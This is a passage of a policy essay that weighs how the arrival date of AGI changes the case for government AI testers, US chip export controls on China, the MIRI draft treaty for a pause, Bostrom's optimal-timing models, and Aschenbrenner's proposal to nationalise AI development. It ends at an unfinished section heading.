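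Elected politicians are also the most able to misuse an agency. Another of Bullock's readers noted that the Supreme Court had just let presidents dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, and argued that expert staffs are hard to build in such conditions. CAISI has less protection than the commission had, and its duties already include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. A future government could use the same experts to justify heavy controls or to reassure the public about a dangerous model. Publishing test methods and results, except where they would help an attacker, would make either kind of misuse harder to hide. It would also leave a record for new staff to learn from after the people who ran the tests had left.

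## Export controls on AI chips

Export controls on AI chips might make the problem worse if AGI comes late, whereas government testers would probably only waste money at worst. The controls limit the computing power that Chinese companies can use now, but they also give China a reason to build a chip industry that American rules can't restrict. If AGI arrives late enough, the benefit B(T) in the formula for a policy's value over time could turn negative.

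### The controls in late 2026

The US began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. A year later it tightened the rules to cover chips that Nvidia and others had designed to fall just below the limits, according to Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*.

In December 2025 President Trump loosened export controls on AI chips, saying Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best, but Chinese chips still don't match it. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which included tests by an independent laboratory in the US and a cap on exports at half the quantity shipped to American customers. The chips also had to pass through the US, which charged a 25% tariff on them.

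From December 2025 to May 2026, US officials approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies. But the buyers also needed permission from Beijing, which mostly withheld it. In November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, while several big Chinese internet companies had received around 10,000 each. Nvidia then announced that it had stopped shipping these chips to China, where it had sold $2.4 billion worth of them and related products in the previous quarter. It didn't explain why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

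That same week, the US moved to limit Chinese companies' use of rented American chips in other countries' data centres, which had been a way around the controls. Under the new rule, exporters need a licence if a data centre anywhere will give Chinese-owned companies access to more than a set amount of computing power (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Exporters also need licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company that meets reporting requirements.

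### If AGI is close

The case for controls under short timelines is that developers need huge numbers of advanced chips to train and run the best models, and China can't yet make enough of them. If the US won't sell them, American developers have a longer lead over Chinese ones when AI starts to automate AI research. Marsh, who is unsure whether the controls are good overall, notes that a longer lead would let the US devote more of its resources to safety without being overtaken.

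The evidence that China can't make enough chips is strong. China's main obstacle is lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) explains that only the Dutch company ASML sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns, and that none has ever reached China. Chinese factories use older immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which can make "7 nm" chips, a generation that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began producing in 2018. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes China's 7 nm chips to ASML machines that it stockpiled before the restrictions. As a rough measure of the difference in scale, SMIC, the leading Chinese manufacturer, took in $8 billion in 2024, compared with TSMC's $122 billion in 2025.

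Chinese companies clearly feel the shortage. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier. Beijing's import limits account for some of that increase. But when the US restricted remote access, Tencent's president said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

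People also get around the controls. The Indian Express describes research that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models. The patterns suggest that developers trained the models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US has never allowed China to buy. In March, American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro in a smuggling case.

For someone who expects AGI in 2028, the export licences of early 2026 were a serious mistake, since most of those chips would still be running when AGI arrived. Beijing did more than Washington to keep them out of China. The argument for export controls is weakest on how American companies would use their lead, because nothing in the rules makes them use it for safety.

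### If AGI is far off

One objection to the controls, if AGI arrives later, is that they create customers for China's own chip industry. Chinese companies that can't get foreign products have to buy domestic ones. Their suppliers then earn money, learn from mistakes and improve, until China no longer needs American chips or Dutch machines. The US would then have lost both its lead in computing power and its ability to threaten a cut-off.

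Jensen Huang made a commercial version of this argument when he ran Nvidia. He called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He had an obvious interest in selling to China, but the history of Chinese lithography gives his argument some support. SMEE, a state-backed company, built a prototype DUV machine in 2011 but has sold almost none since, because chipmakers preferred ASML's.

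The controls changed what those factories could buy. After the US cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, Huawei began supporting Chinese equipment makers. Chinese chipmakers have since bought many more domestic machines for etching, depositing and cleaning materials. SMIC has reportedly tested a more advanced DUV machine from Yuliangsheng, a company in Huawei's network. Low and colleagues consider such testing essential because toolmakers need data from working factories to improve their machines.

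### When China could make its own machines

The AI Futures Project and the research group The Substrate published the forecast by Low and colleagues in June 2026. It is about when Chinese-made machines could enter large-scale commercial use, a stage that takes much longer to reach than a working prototype.

The forecast uses two methods. One measures how long the world's chip industry took to develop a technology and adds that time to the date China started. For example, 30 years passed between the first DUV research machine in 1988 and TSMC's 7 nm production in 2018. SMEE was founded in 2002, so adding 30 years gives 2032. The other method matches China's best machine to an old ASML one. Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype resembles what ASML had in 2007, and ASML needed another 8 to 11 years, which gives 2033 to 2036.

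| Chinese-made machines in large-scale use | From the industry's history | From ASML's machines |
|---|---|---|
| DUV, for 7 nm chips | 2032–2038 | 2033–2036 |
| EUV, for 5 nm chips and better | 2038–2044 | 2037–2039 |

These ranges show how the answer changes with different start and end points. They aren't confidence intervals, and they all rest largely on one company's experience.

China might develop advanced lithography machines faster than ASML did. It already knows which approaches worked, it has hired former ASML employees, and its spies have repeatedly hacked the company. It can buy second-hand parts, and the third phase of its national chip fund has $48 billion to invest. AI could also speed up the engineering, so when China becomes self-sufficient depends partly on AI progress. But China's suppliers and chipmakers have less experience than ASML's partners had, and a single missing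 component can hold up the whole machine.

Other forecasts differ a lot. In 2024 ASML's chief executive put China 10 to 15 years behind. Dylan Patel, of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV ones by 2030. According to Tom's Hardware, the Chinese government wants its EUV machine to produce chips by 2028, though people who spoke to Reuters thought 2030 was more realistic. A Chinese EUV light source has reached about 100 watts, compared with roughly 600 for ASML's.

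These EUV predictions conflict less than they seem to, because ASML's own EUV machines were arguably pre-commercial for 13 years, from 2006 to 2019. A Chinese machine that printed some chips in 2030 could still be a decade from mass production. The DUV forecasts do conflict, however. If Patel's date is right, China would become independent at 7 nm several years earlier.

China can also increase chip output before its own chipmaking machines are ready. It imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024 and can still buy one model that can make 7 nm chips. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would block sales of that model to China. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report on an investigation by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that country-wide controls had stopped only the most advanced chipmaking equipment.

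### Would China have done this anyway?

Supporters of the controls reply, with good evidence, that China wanted its own chip industry long before the US restricted anything. The government backed SMEE's DUV programme in 2002, started another lithography programme in 2008 and made EUV a national goal in 2015. The US didn't press the Netherlands to block an EUV sale until 2019. Beijing's refusal of the H200s in Hong Kong, which its own companies want, also supports this view. But Beijing might be less wary of American chips if the US had never cut off the supply, and Chinese chipmakers gained many of their customers after the controls began.

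Whether the controls make sense also depends on what the US would have done instead. If it had kept selling, China would have had plenty of computing power through the 2020s and 2030s but would have remained dependent on foreign suppliers. The US could then have cut it off shortly before AGI. But nobody might know when AGI is close, and China could stockpile chips and chipmaking machines in the meantime, as it did with DUV lithography machines.

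China has already concluded that American chip supplies are unreliable, and a new offer of chips won't easily change that view. The long-timeline objection is therefore more convincing as a criticism of the original decision in 2022 than as a reason to lift the controls now. New restrictions might still push China further towards domestic chips, but they aren't the only pressure. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) reports that Chinese analysts think demand for affordable AI services in China could also speed up the switch. The analysts expect tighter controls to limit access to advanced computing power only partly, but the article appeared in a Chinese state newspaper, which has reason to play down the controls' effect.

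### Can a lead in computing power grow?

Supporters also argue that an early lead can compound. Better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips, and they help researchers build the next models. Suppose the US and China have equal computing power in 2026, and then America's triples every year while China's doubles. The US would have 2.25 times as much as China in 2028 and about 17 times as much in 2033. By 2040 it would have almost 300 times as much, but that figure is unreliable because China's growth would speed up once it could mass-produce advanced chips.

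A given advantage is also worth more time if computing power grows slowly. If the US has R times China's computing power and China's grows by a factor of g each year, China reaches the current American level after:

years behind = log R / log g

A tenfold advantage in computing power over China amounts to a lead of about two years if China's computing power triples annually, and nearly six if it grows by 50% a year. So slow progress toward AGI doesn't necessarily make a lead in chips less useful.

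A developer with far fewer chips can still catch up by training a model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. Tao cites a CNBC report that tighter chip controls, together with efforts to limit distillation, could widen the gap between the best American and Chinese models through 2027. Chip controls alone might achieve less.

### Three arrival dates

Using the dates from Low and colleagues, the verdict changes roughly as follows.

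| AGI arrives in | Chinese chipmaking by then | What the controls achieve | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Advanced production relies on imported machines | China has fewer chips during the critical years, if enforcement works | Keep them and close the gaps |
| 2033 | Domestic DUV machines may just be entering mass use | China still lacks EUV, and the American lead may have grown | Probably keep them, especially on machines |
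| 2040 | Domestic DUV is likely and EUV is possible | The US has little left to withhold | Doubtful, and possibly harmful |

If Patel is right about DUV, the case for export controls is weaker if AGI arrives in 2033. If it arrives in 2040, the case depends on how much the controls sped up China's own chipmaking. If they brought Chinese EUV forward from 2045 to 2040, China could have nearly as much computing power in 2040 as it would have had by importing chips, and the US could no longer take it away. A deal like Plan A would also be harder to run, because it relies on there being only a few chip factories to supervise.

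Export controls should treat chips separately from the machines that make them. An H200 sold in 2026 will be obsolete well before 2040, but a lithography machine can keep producing chips for years, and engineers can take it apart to learn how it works. Someone who expects AGI to take a long time might therefore favor selling China older chips, to take customers away from Chinese manufacturers, while still withholding the machines. The H200 policy partly tested this approach. Its main weakness, as the chips in Hong Kong show, is that China can refuse to buy.

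### What would settle it

Low and colleagues recommend ignoring announcements of breakthroughs and watching whether Chinese factories use domestic machines to make real chips. Yuliangsheng reportedly hopes to begin mass production of its DUV machine as early as 2027. If SMIC installs many of these machines and a high share of the chips it makes with them work, self-sufficiency could come sooner than the forecast of the early 2030s. If the machines are still being tested in 2029, that forecast will look too early.

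Researchers could estimate how much the controls matter by comparing types of equipment that the US restricted with similar types that it didn't. If Chinese suppliers gained customers equally fast in both, China was probably going to build the industry anyway. If they gained customers much faster where the US had cut off supplies, the long-timeline objection would be stronger.

The November 2026 rule offers a quicker test of the short-timeline case. If Chinese developers lose access to rented chips and their models fall further behind during 2027, the controls are working as their supporters intended. If the gap stays the same despite strict enforcement, computing power matters less than both sides assume.

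## What a pause costs if AGI is far off

A pause would stop the most advanced AI work everywhere, including in the countries that impose it, whereas export controls slow development in one country. If AGI was going to arrive in 2028, a pause starting in 2027 would give safety researchers time they wouldn't otherwise have had, but if it wasn't coming until 2040, they would have had much of that time anyway.

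### A draft treaty

The most detailed plan for a pause comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe before somebody builds it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that the US and China would lead. The treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence, but it also restricts far less capable systems because nobody knows how much further progress would produce superintelligence.

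| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Training with less than 10²² operations | Free |
| Further training of existing models | Banned above 10²³ operations |
| Owning chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) | Only in declared, monitored facilities, within 120 days |
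| Research into better general-purpose AI or better AI chips | Monitored or banned |

The treaty bans training runs that use more than a hundredth of the computation that brings a developer under California's SB 53. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the best of its time, took about three times the treaty's limit. The treaty would therefore stop ordinary commercial work on the day it took effect. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed the limit by mid-2025, and the treaty would let people keep using them. It also allows exceptions for safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

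To detect violations, governments would rely on their spies, whistleblowers and up to 20 surprise inspections a year in each country. As a last resort, the treaty would let countries sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware of anyone who seems to be building superintelligence.

The restrictions have no end date, and Scher and colleagues expect to need them for "potentially decades". Conditions for lifting them might include a record of several years in which researchers had solved alignment problems, wide agreement that the methods work, and a single, globally monitored project to build advanced AI. The parties would review the treaty every three years, but the US and China could each veto any higher limit. Either government could therefore keep the restrictions in force after the other stopped supporting them, unless the other withdrew from the treaty.

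Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under the treaty the world would forgo useful AI, the US would give up its technological lead, inspections could leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They also accept that it would create some openings for authoritarian government. They argue that it is still worth pursuing because racing to superintelligence is riskier, and they consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. They don't think the treaty is politically possible yet.

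### Costs that grow with the wait

The costs of a pause rise at different speeds, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

| Cost | What is known | What is conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Lost medicine and economic growth | About 170,000 people die every day | How many of them better AI would save, and when |
| Enforcement | Nuclear inspectors already monitor more than 700 facilities | What it would cost to monitor chips and research |
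| Surveillance and concentrated power | Secrecy laws from the 1940s are still in force | Whether governments would abuse the new powers |
| Unused chips | Computing power has grown quickly | How abrupt progress would be after a pause |
| Weakening compliance | Several countries built nuclear weapons outside the main treaty | How long an AI treaty would hold |

Lost growth is probably the largest economic cost, and it rises faster than the length of the pause. Suppose, purely for illustration, that better AI would have added half a percentage point to annual growth in the American economy, which produces about $30 trillion a year. The country would lose about $150 billion in the first year of a pause, $300 billion in the second and $450 billion in the third, because each year's missing growth adds to the last. A three-year pause would cost about $0.9 trillion, and a fifteen-year pause would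 cost about $18 trillion, or twenty times as much. The formula used earlier for a policy's value assumes a constant annual cost, so it understates the cost of a long pause.

Enforcement would probably be cheap by comparison. If the treaty covered 1,000 data centres, each with four resident inspectors costing $350,000 a year apiece, the inspectors would cost $1.4 billion a year, or $21 billion over fifteen years. The number of data centres is a guess, and spying and surprise inspections would add to the cost, but even ten times that total would be small next to the lost growth.

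The burden of the surveillance is harder to measure. Governments would interview researchers, track where former AI researchers work and place auditors in some organisations. Teaching or publishing banned research would be illegal. The draft models this on the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes some information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. That law shows that research controls are feasible, but also that they can last for eighty years.

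Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence, which would be a far worse concentration of power. This reply is strongest if superintelligence is close. If it is fifteen years away, people would live under the controls for fifteen years before they prevented that outcome.

Compliance could weaken for political reasons. At any constant yearly risk of collapse, a treaty is less likely to survive the longer it has to last. With a 5% risk, a figure invented for illustration, it would have an 86% chance of lasting three years and a 46% chance of lasting fifteen. A treaty signed in 2027 to prevent a danger that arrives in 2040 has to survive thirteen years before it is needed.

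A pause could also weaken as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. If that continued, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026 would need only 10²⁴ about four years later, which the treaty permits with approval. After about eight years it would need only 10²², which nobody would have to report. If the treaty's ban on research slowed the improvement to 20% a year, the fall to 10²⁴ would take about 25 years. Only a short pause could survive without this ban, so the most intrusive part of the treaty becomes more necessary the later AGI arrives.

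Those figures describe average progress, but the transformer, the design behind modern language models, delivered about two years' worth of improvement at once. If a similar discovery came during a pause, inspectors would have little warning.

### The unused-chips problem

If factories keep making AI chips during a pause on large training runs, developers could make a sudden leap when the pause ends. Researchers call this a "hardware overhang". *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) lists it among the factors that could make AI more dangerous, and the AI Futures Project's critics raised the same worry about Plan A.

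Suppose the world's stock of AI computing power doubles every year, and training runs would normally grow at the same rate. After a five-year pause, developers could immediately train a model with 32 times as much computation as before. In effect they would take five years of progress in one step, with no chance to learn from the models in between.

How much this leap matters depends on how far away AGI was when the pause began. If it was a year away, the first large training run after the pause could produce a system more capable than AGI. If it was thirteen years away, the same leap would still leave eight years to adjust before AGI. In that case, though, the pause might not delay AGI at all. The world would go without better AI for five years, catch up in one step and still reach AGI in 2040.

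These examples assume companies would keep buying chips they couldn't use for training. Some wouldn't, though they would still need chips to run existing models. The draft treaty also bans research into better chips, and it lets the US and China limit each year's production to little more than what replacing old chips requires, since chips last only a few years. These restrictions would shrink the leap, but they would also increase the pause's economic cost by leaving fewer chips to run the AI systems that people are still allowed to use.

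An overhang after an AI pause is plausible, but its size is a guess. There has never been a long pause, so nobody has measured the effect.

### How long a delay is worth

Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* first made many people worry about AI, weighs waiting against risk in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He considers only people who are already alive and asks which launch date would give them the longest expected lives.

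He assumes that people alive today would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, so about 2.5% of them would die each year. If a launch succeeded, medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and they would live another 1,400 years on average. If it failed, everyone would die. Under these assumptions, launching immediately is better than never launching unless the chance of failure exceeds 97%.

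But people can also launch later. Safety research lowers the chance of failure in the meantime, while ordinary deaths continue. The best delay is:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the chance of failure if the launch happened today, and r is the rate at which safety research reduces it. The death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ and m₁. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero.

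Take a 20% chance of failure that falls by 10% of its value each year. Then r is about 0.105, m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400, which gives:

t* = (1/0.105) × ln[0.2 × 0.130 / 0.0243] ≈ 0.67 years

So the best delay is about eight months, after which the chance of failure is still 18.6%. At that point, another year of research would reduce the risk by about two percentage points, but 2.5% of people would die during that year, and a launch would probably have saved most of them. The two effects cancel out, and any further delay would lose more lives than it saves.

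The following delays come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. At a 3% discount rate, each year of life counts 3% less than the one before.

| Yearly fall in risk | 20% risk today | 20% risk, with discounting | 80% risk today | 80% risk, with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14.3 years | 75.8 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 13.8 years | 15.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 4.6 years | 4.6 years |
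| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.9 years | 1.9 years |

A higher risk always justifies a longer delay. Faster research can justify a longer or a shorter one. When research is very slow, waiting achieves too little to be worthwhile unless the risk is high, and when it is very fast, a short delay is enough. Discounting favours delay because it reduces the value of the distant centuries of life that a launch might win. But it can favour an earlier launch if life afterwards would be much better as well as longer. With a 20% risk and 10% yearly progress, making life after a launch twice as good reduces the best delay under discounting from 2.6 years to zero.

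### The same sum with a later AGI

Bostrom's formula gives a best launch date as well as a length of pause. If the risk falls steadily from 2027 onwards, that date is the same whether people spent the intervening years pausing AI or hadn't invented it yet. Each year before AGI becomes possible therefore shortens the pause needed to reach it. The table applies his formula without discounting and assumes that safety research reduces the risk by 10% a year from January 2027.

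| Risk if AGI were launched in January 2027 | Best pause if AGI becomes possible in January 2030 | Best pause if it becomes possible in January 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | None |
| 50% | 6.4 years | None |
| 80% | 10.8 years | 10 months |
| 95% | 12.5 years | 2.5 years |

Even someone who thinks AGI built today would almost certainly kill everyone would want only a short pause in 2040, provided safety research had advanced at the assumed rate by then. If it advanced at 1% a year, thirteen years would barely help. A long wait for AGI helps only if people spend it on safety, and companies selling ever better products may not do that.

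The timing of a pause matters too. Bostrom advises moving quickly until AGI is possible and slowly after that ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can test the real system instead of guessing what it will be like. If a year of research cuts the risk by 5% before that point and by 50% in the first year after it, a three-year pause in 2027 would lower a 20% risk to about 17%, while a one-year pause once the system exists would lower it to 10%.

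The short delays depend heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If a successful launch added only 20 years to the average life, the best delay in the worked example would rise from eight months to almost eleven years. Bostrom doubts that AI systems just short of AGI would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments need long trials, but in his model superintelligence cuts them at once. His answers also depend on how long a person has left to live. With the same research progress, someone with 10 years left should accept a 48% chance of failure, but someone with 60 years left only 13%.

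In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the kind of acceleration he sees in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The paper does favour speed, but its case rests on counting only people alive now. In a reply to readers on LessWrong, the writer, apparently Bostrom, says he wouldn't argue that this is the correct view.

### Growth against extinction

In Bostrom's summary of *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones models an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant risk of extinction each year it runs, and a planner has to decide when to switch it off. The best time to do so depends greatly on how quickly extra income matters less to people as they get richer.

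A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that being alive at today's income is worth 5 units, and that every ten years of AI doubles income but has a 10% chance of killing everyone. If each doubling adds 0.69 units, the first decade is worth the risk, because 0.9 × 5.69 is about 5.12, which is more than 5. So is the second decade, but not the third. Now suppose the first doubling adds only 0.5 units and later ones add less. Then 0.9 × 5.5 is 4.95, which is less than 5, so the planner should never switch the AI on.

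Jones also finds that people should accept much more risk if AI lowers death rates, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra income does. His result supports stopping only once people are rich enough and AI is dangerous enough. If the systems of the late 2020s carry almost no risk of extinction, pausing them gives up growth for little added safety.

### Counting future generations

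People who care about everyone who might ever live reach a very different answer from Bostrom's. They see 62 million deaths in a year of delay as a tragedy, but extinction would also prevent all future lives. For them, the main danger of waiting is that something else, such as an engineered pandemic, destroys humanity first. McAleese concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk of extinction if AI is more dangerous than those other threats combined, and to increase it if AI is less dangerous.

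Binder's (2021) rule in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* is that waiting is worthwhile as long as each year of safety research raises the chance of a safe launch by a larger proportion than other dangers lower the chance of surviving until then. If the same 20% risk falls by 10% a year, and other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, the best delay is about 29 years instead of eight months, and the risk at launch is just under 1%. If the other dangers are ten times as likely to end humanity, the best delay is about eight years and the risk at launch is almost 9%. Binder was surprised by how easily taking a risk of a few percent could be rational.

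With the lower figure, someone who expects AGI in 2040 should still want a pause of about 16 years. That is a strong case for being able to pause in 2040, but a much weaker one for pausing in 2027, when the research would continue with or without a pause.

### PauseAI's answer

PauseAI, which campaigns for an international halt to the most powerful AI, thinks the case for an indefinite pause doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, because a pause is justified until developers can show that their systems are safe. Regulators don't approve an untested medicine just because its side effects might take fifteen years to appear. The company has to prove the medicine is safe first, however long that takes.

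The argument for a pause still has force if AGI is far off. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, which averages about 1.7% a year. If AGI had a 10% chance of causing extinction, the risk would be about 0.17% a year, or one in 600. Scher and colleagues point out that the nuclear industry and others take strict precautions against much less likely accidents that would kill far fewer people. Governments also wouldn't have to guess a date if the pause ended when safety had been shown.

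But the argument still depends partly on timelines, because it needs a reason to stop training *now*. The usual reason is that nobody can be sure the next model will be safe, which is a claim about how close the danger is. Someone who was sure that AGI was at least fifteen years away could accept everything PauseAI says about proof and still allow another ten years of training. Most people aren't sure, so the risk from the next model is still a reason to stop, but it is a weaker one the later they expect AGI.

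The argument also rests on the assumption that waiting does little harm compared with extinction. That is reasonable for someone who counts future generations. But if only people alive today count, then in Bostrom's model waiting eventually does more harm than good, unless the risk is extreme and safety research achieves nothing.

The hardest premise to defend is that developers could show safety during a pause. The treaty requires years of success at solving alignment problems, but researchers would be working with old or small models. They might solve those models' problems without knowing whether the solutions would work on far more capable ones. If nobody could meet the standard, the pause would become a permanent ban. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could backfire, along with driving AI work into secret or military projects. He also warns that if people decide an early pause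 was pointless, they will be less willing to pause later when it would help.

### A ban on systems that don't exist yet

PauseAI's claim is much stronger for a ban that applies only above a level of ability that AI hasn't reached. Like Plan A's capability limit, such a ban would have little effect for years if AGI is far off. A sceptic who thinks AGI will never come should expect the only cost to be monitoring. A pause on today's systems, however, would start costing money immediately, whether or not the sceptic is right.

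Suppose an immediate pause, like the invented costly policy from earlier, has a benefit of 50 units and costs 5 a year. Suppose also that a later ban costs 0.5 a year for monitoring until it takes effect, two years before AGI would have arrived, and 5 a year from then on. The ban's expected benefit is only 40 because inspectors might miss the point at which it should take effect. Both policies cost the same after AGI's original arrival date, so the comparison can stop there.

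| AGI would have arrived in | Net value of pausing now | Net value of the later ban |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 35 | 29.5 |
| 13 years | −15 | 24.5 |

With these numbers, pausing now is better than a later ban if AGI is less than about four years away. The exact threshold means little, but the later ban loses far less value the further off AGI is. The threshold would be higher if inspectors were much more likely to miss the moment when the ban should begin.

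That possibility is the main reason Scher and colleagues want to stop early. They say they would prefer to limit what AI can do rather than the computation used to train it, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. If developers train a dangerous model by mistake, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains new ones, which requires more intrusive inspections. Chips also spread to more places over time, and states may build secret data centres. A government that waits for proof of danger may no longer be able to enforce a ban.

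Some of these problems get easier with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chips with secure built-in monitoring would take two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would have to visit data centres in person or make sure the chips were switched off. They also describe a staged version of the treaty that starts with transparency and trust-building measures. Governments would hardly have time for these early stages if AGI is due in 2028, but could finish them well before any ban had to take effect if it is due in 2040.

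## Nationalising AI development

A government could take over AI development either by buying the companies or by directing them so closely that ownership hardly matters. Aschenbrenner predicted a government project of the second kind for 2027 or 2028, and much of his argument weakens if superintelligence arrives later than he expected.

### The case for a government project

In Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner says that he is mainly predicting a takeover, though he also calls it the only sane option. His argument has four premises:

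1. AGI arrives around 2027, and superintelligence soon follows.
2. Superintelligence decides wars. A lead of a few months could be enough, and America's existing weapons would probably be obsolete by the early 2030s.
3. Private companies can't keep it from foreign spies. In June 2024 he expected American laboratories to leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024).
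4. No chief executive should command such a weapon, so an elected government has to.

In "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner compares a government AGI project to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, so he doesn't expect researchers to become soldiers or civil servants. He expects the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

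The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, also wanted a government programme. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission defined AGI more strictly than usual, as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. It wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary to give their supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in American defence procurement, which requires suppliers to fill those orders first.

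All 12 commissioners voted for the report, but the AGI programme was only one of its 32 recommendations. A year later, their top recommendation was to create a single agency for export controls and sanctions, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*.

### Which premises survive a later date

The first premise is false by definition if AGI comes in the 2030s or later. Kannegieter (2024) disputed it in *AI Timelines and National Security* two months after Aschenbrenner published.

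The second argument could still hold whenever superintelligence arrives, but a lead of a few months is decisive only if AI is improving extremely fast. At the speed Aschenbrenner expects, a six-month lead equals five years of ordinary research, but it equals only six months of it during the slower years beforehand.

The third premise matters less if AGI is a long way off, because secrets lose value over time. The best model of 2027, if stolen, would be worth little by 2040. Rivals can also catch up without stealing anything. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which largely matched the leading American models, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report. The report doesn't establish how Moonshot achieved this, but if the company relied on its own research, better security in American laboratories wouldn't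 have stopped it.

Of the premises behind nationalisation, the objection to private control depends least on when AGI arrives. If a company could build something capable of overthrowing a government, voters would have good reason to want control over it, whether in 2028 or 2048. But they wouldn't need that control ten years before the company could build it. Aschenbrenner himself allows that ordinary regulation might be appropriate if AI develops more slowly.

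His argument therefore supports starting a government project a few years before superintelligence, whenever that arrives. The dates 2027 and 2028 come from his forecast.

### Paying for ten years or more

The Manhattan Project was too short to be a good guide to the cost of a long programme. The table compares it with two American space programmes, using approximate costs in 2008 to 2010 dollars.

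| Programme | Duration | Total cost | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 5 fiscal years | $22 billion | $4.4 billion |
| Apollo | 14 fiscal years | $98 billion | $7 billion |
| Space Shuttle | About 40 years | $200 billion | $5 billion |

The Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of American output in its most expensive year. The same share of today's $30 trillion economy would be $120 billion a year, or $360 billion over three years and $1.8 trillion over fifteen. Even at that rate, it would take more than eight years to pay for the trillion-dollar computing cluster Aschenbrenner has in mind, and its chips would need replacing every few years.

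Only part of this would be an extra cost to the country, since investors already pay for much of AI development. They expect to earn their money back by selling access to the models. A government project could do the same only if it let the public use its models, so taxpayers would have to pay more if it kept more of them secret.

Apollo and the Shuttle also show two ways a long project can go wrong. The US stopped flying to the Moon in 1972, three years after the first landing, because politicians had lost interest. The Shuttle program flew for thirty years but completed only 135 missions, far fewer than its planners had promised. An AI project that started in 2027 could lose political support before AGI arrived, or continue long after private companies could have done the work better.

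### Losing competition

Merging companies would give the project an advantage at first. Suppose three equally large developers combine their computers and can train a model with three times as much computation. At Aschenbrenner's estimated rate of progress, which is tenfold a year, this saves:

log₁₀(3) ≈ 0.48 years

Now suppose that without competitors the merged project advances 10% more slowly. It loses a tenth of a year every year, so its 0.48-year advantage is gone after about five years. After fifteen years it's about a year behind where the separate companies would have been. The 10% figure is invented, and the companies would also gain by sharing their research secrets, but the merger clearly looks better if AGI is close.

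Some supporters of nationalisation would welcome slower progress. Aschenbrenner worries that competing companies will neglect safety, whereas a single project that was ahead of its rivals could use some of its lead for safety research. That benefit would come mostly at the end, when the systems became dangerous, but the US would give up competition between companies for all the years before AGI arrived.

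### Secrets and changes of president

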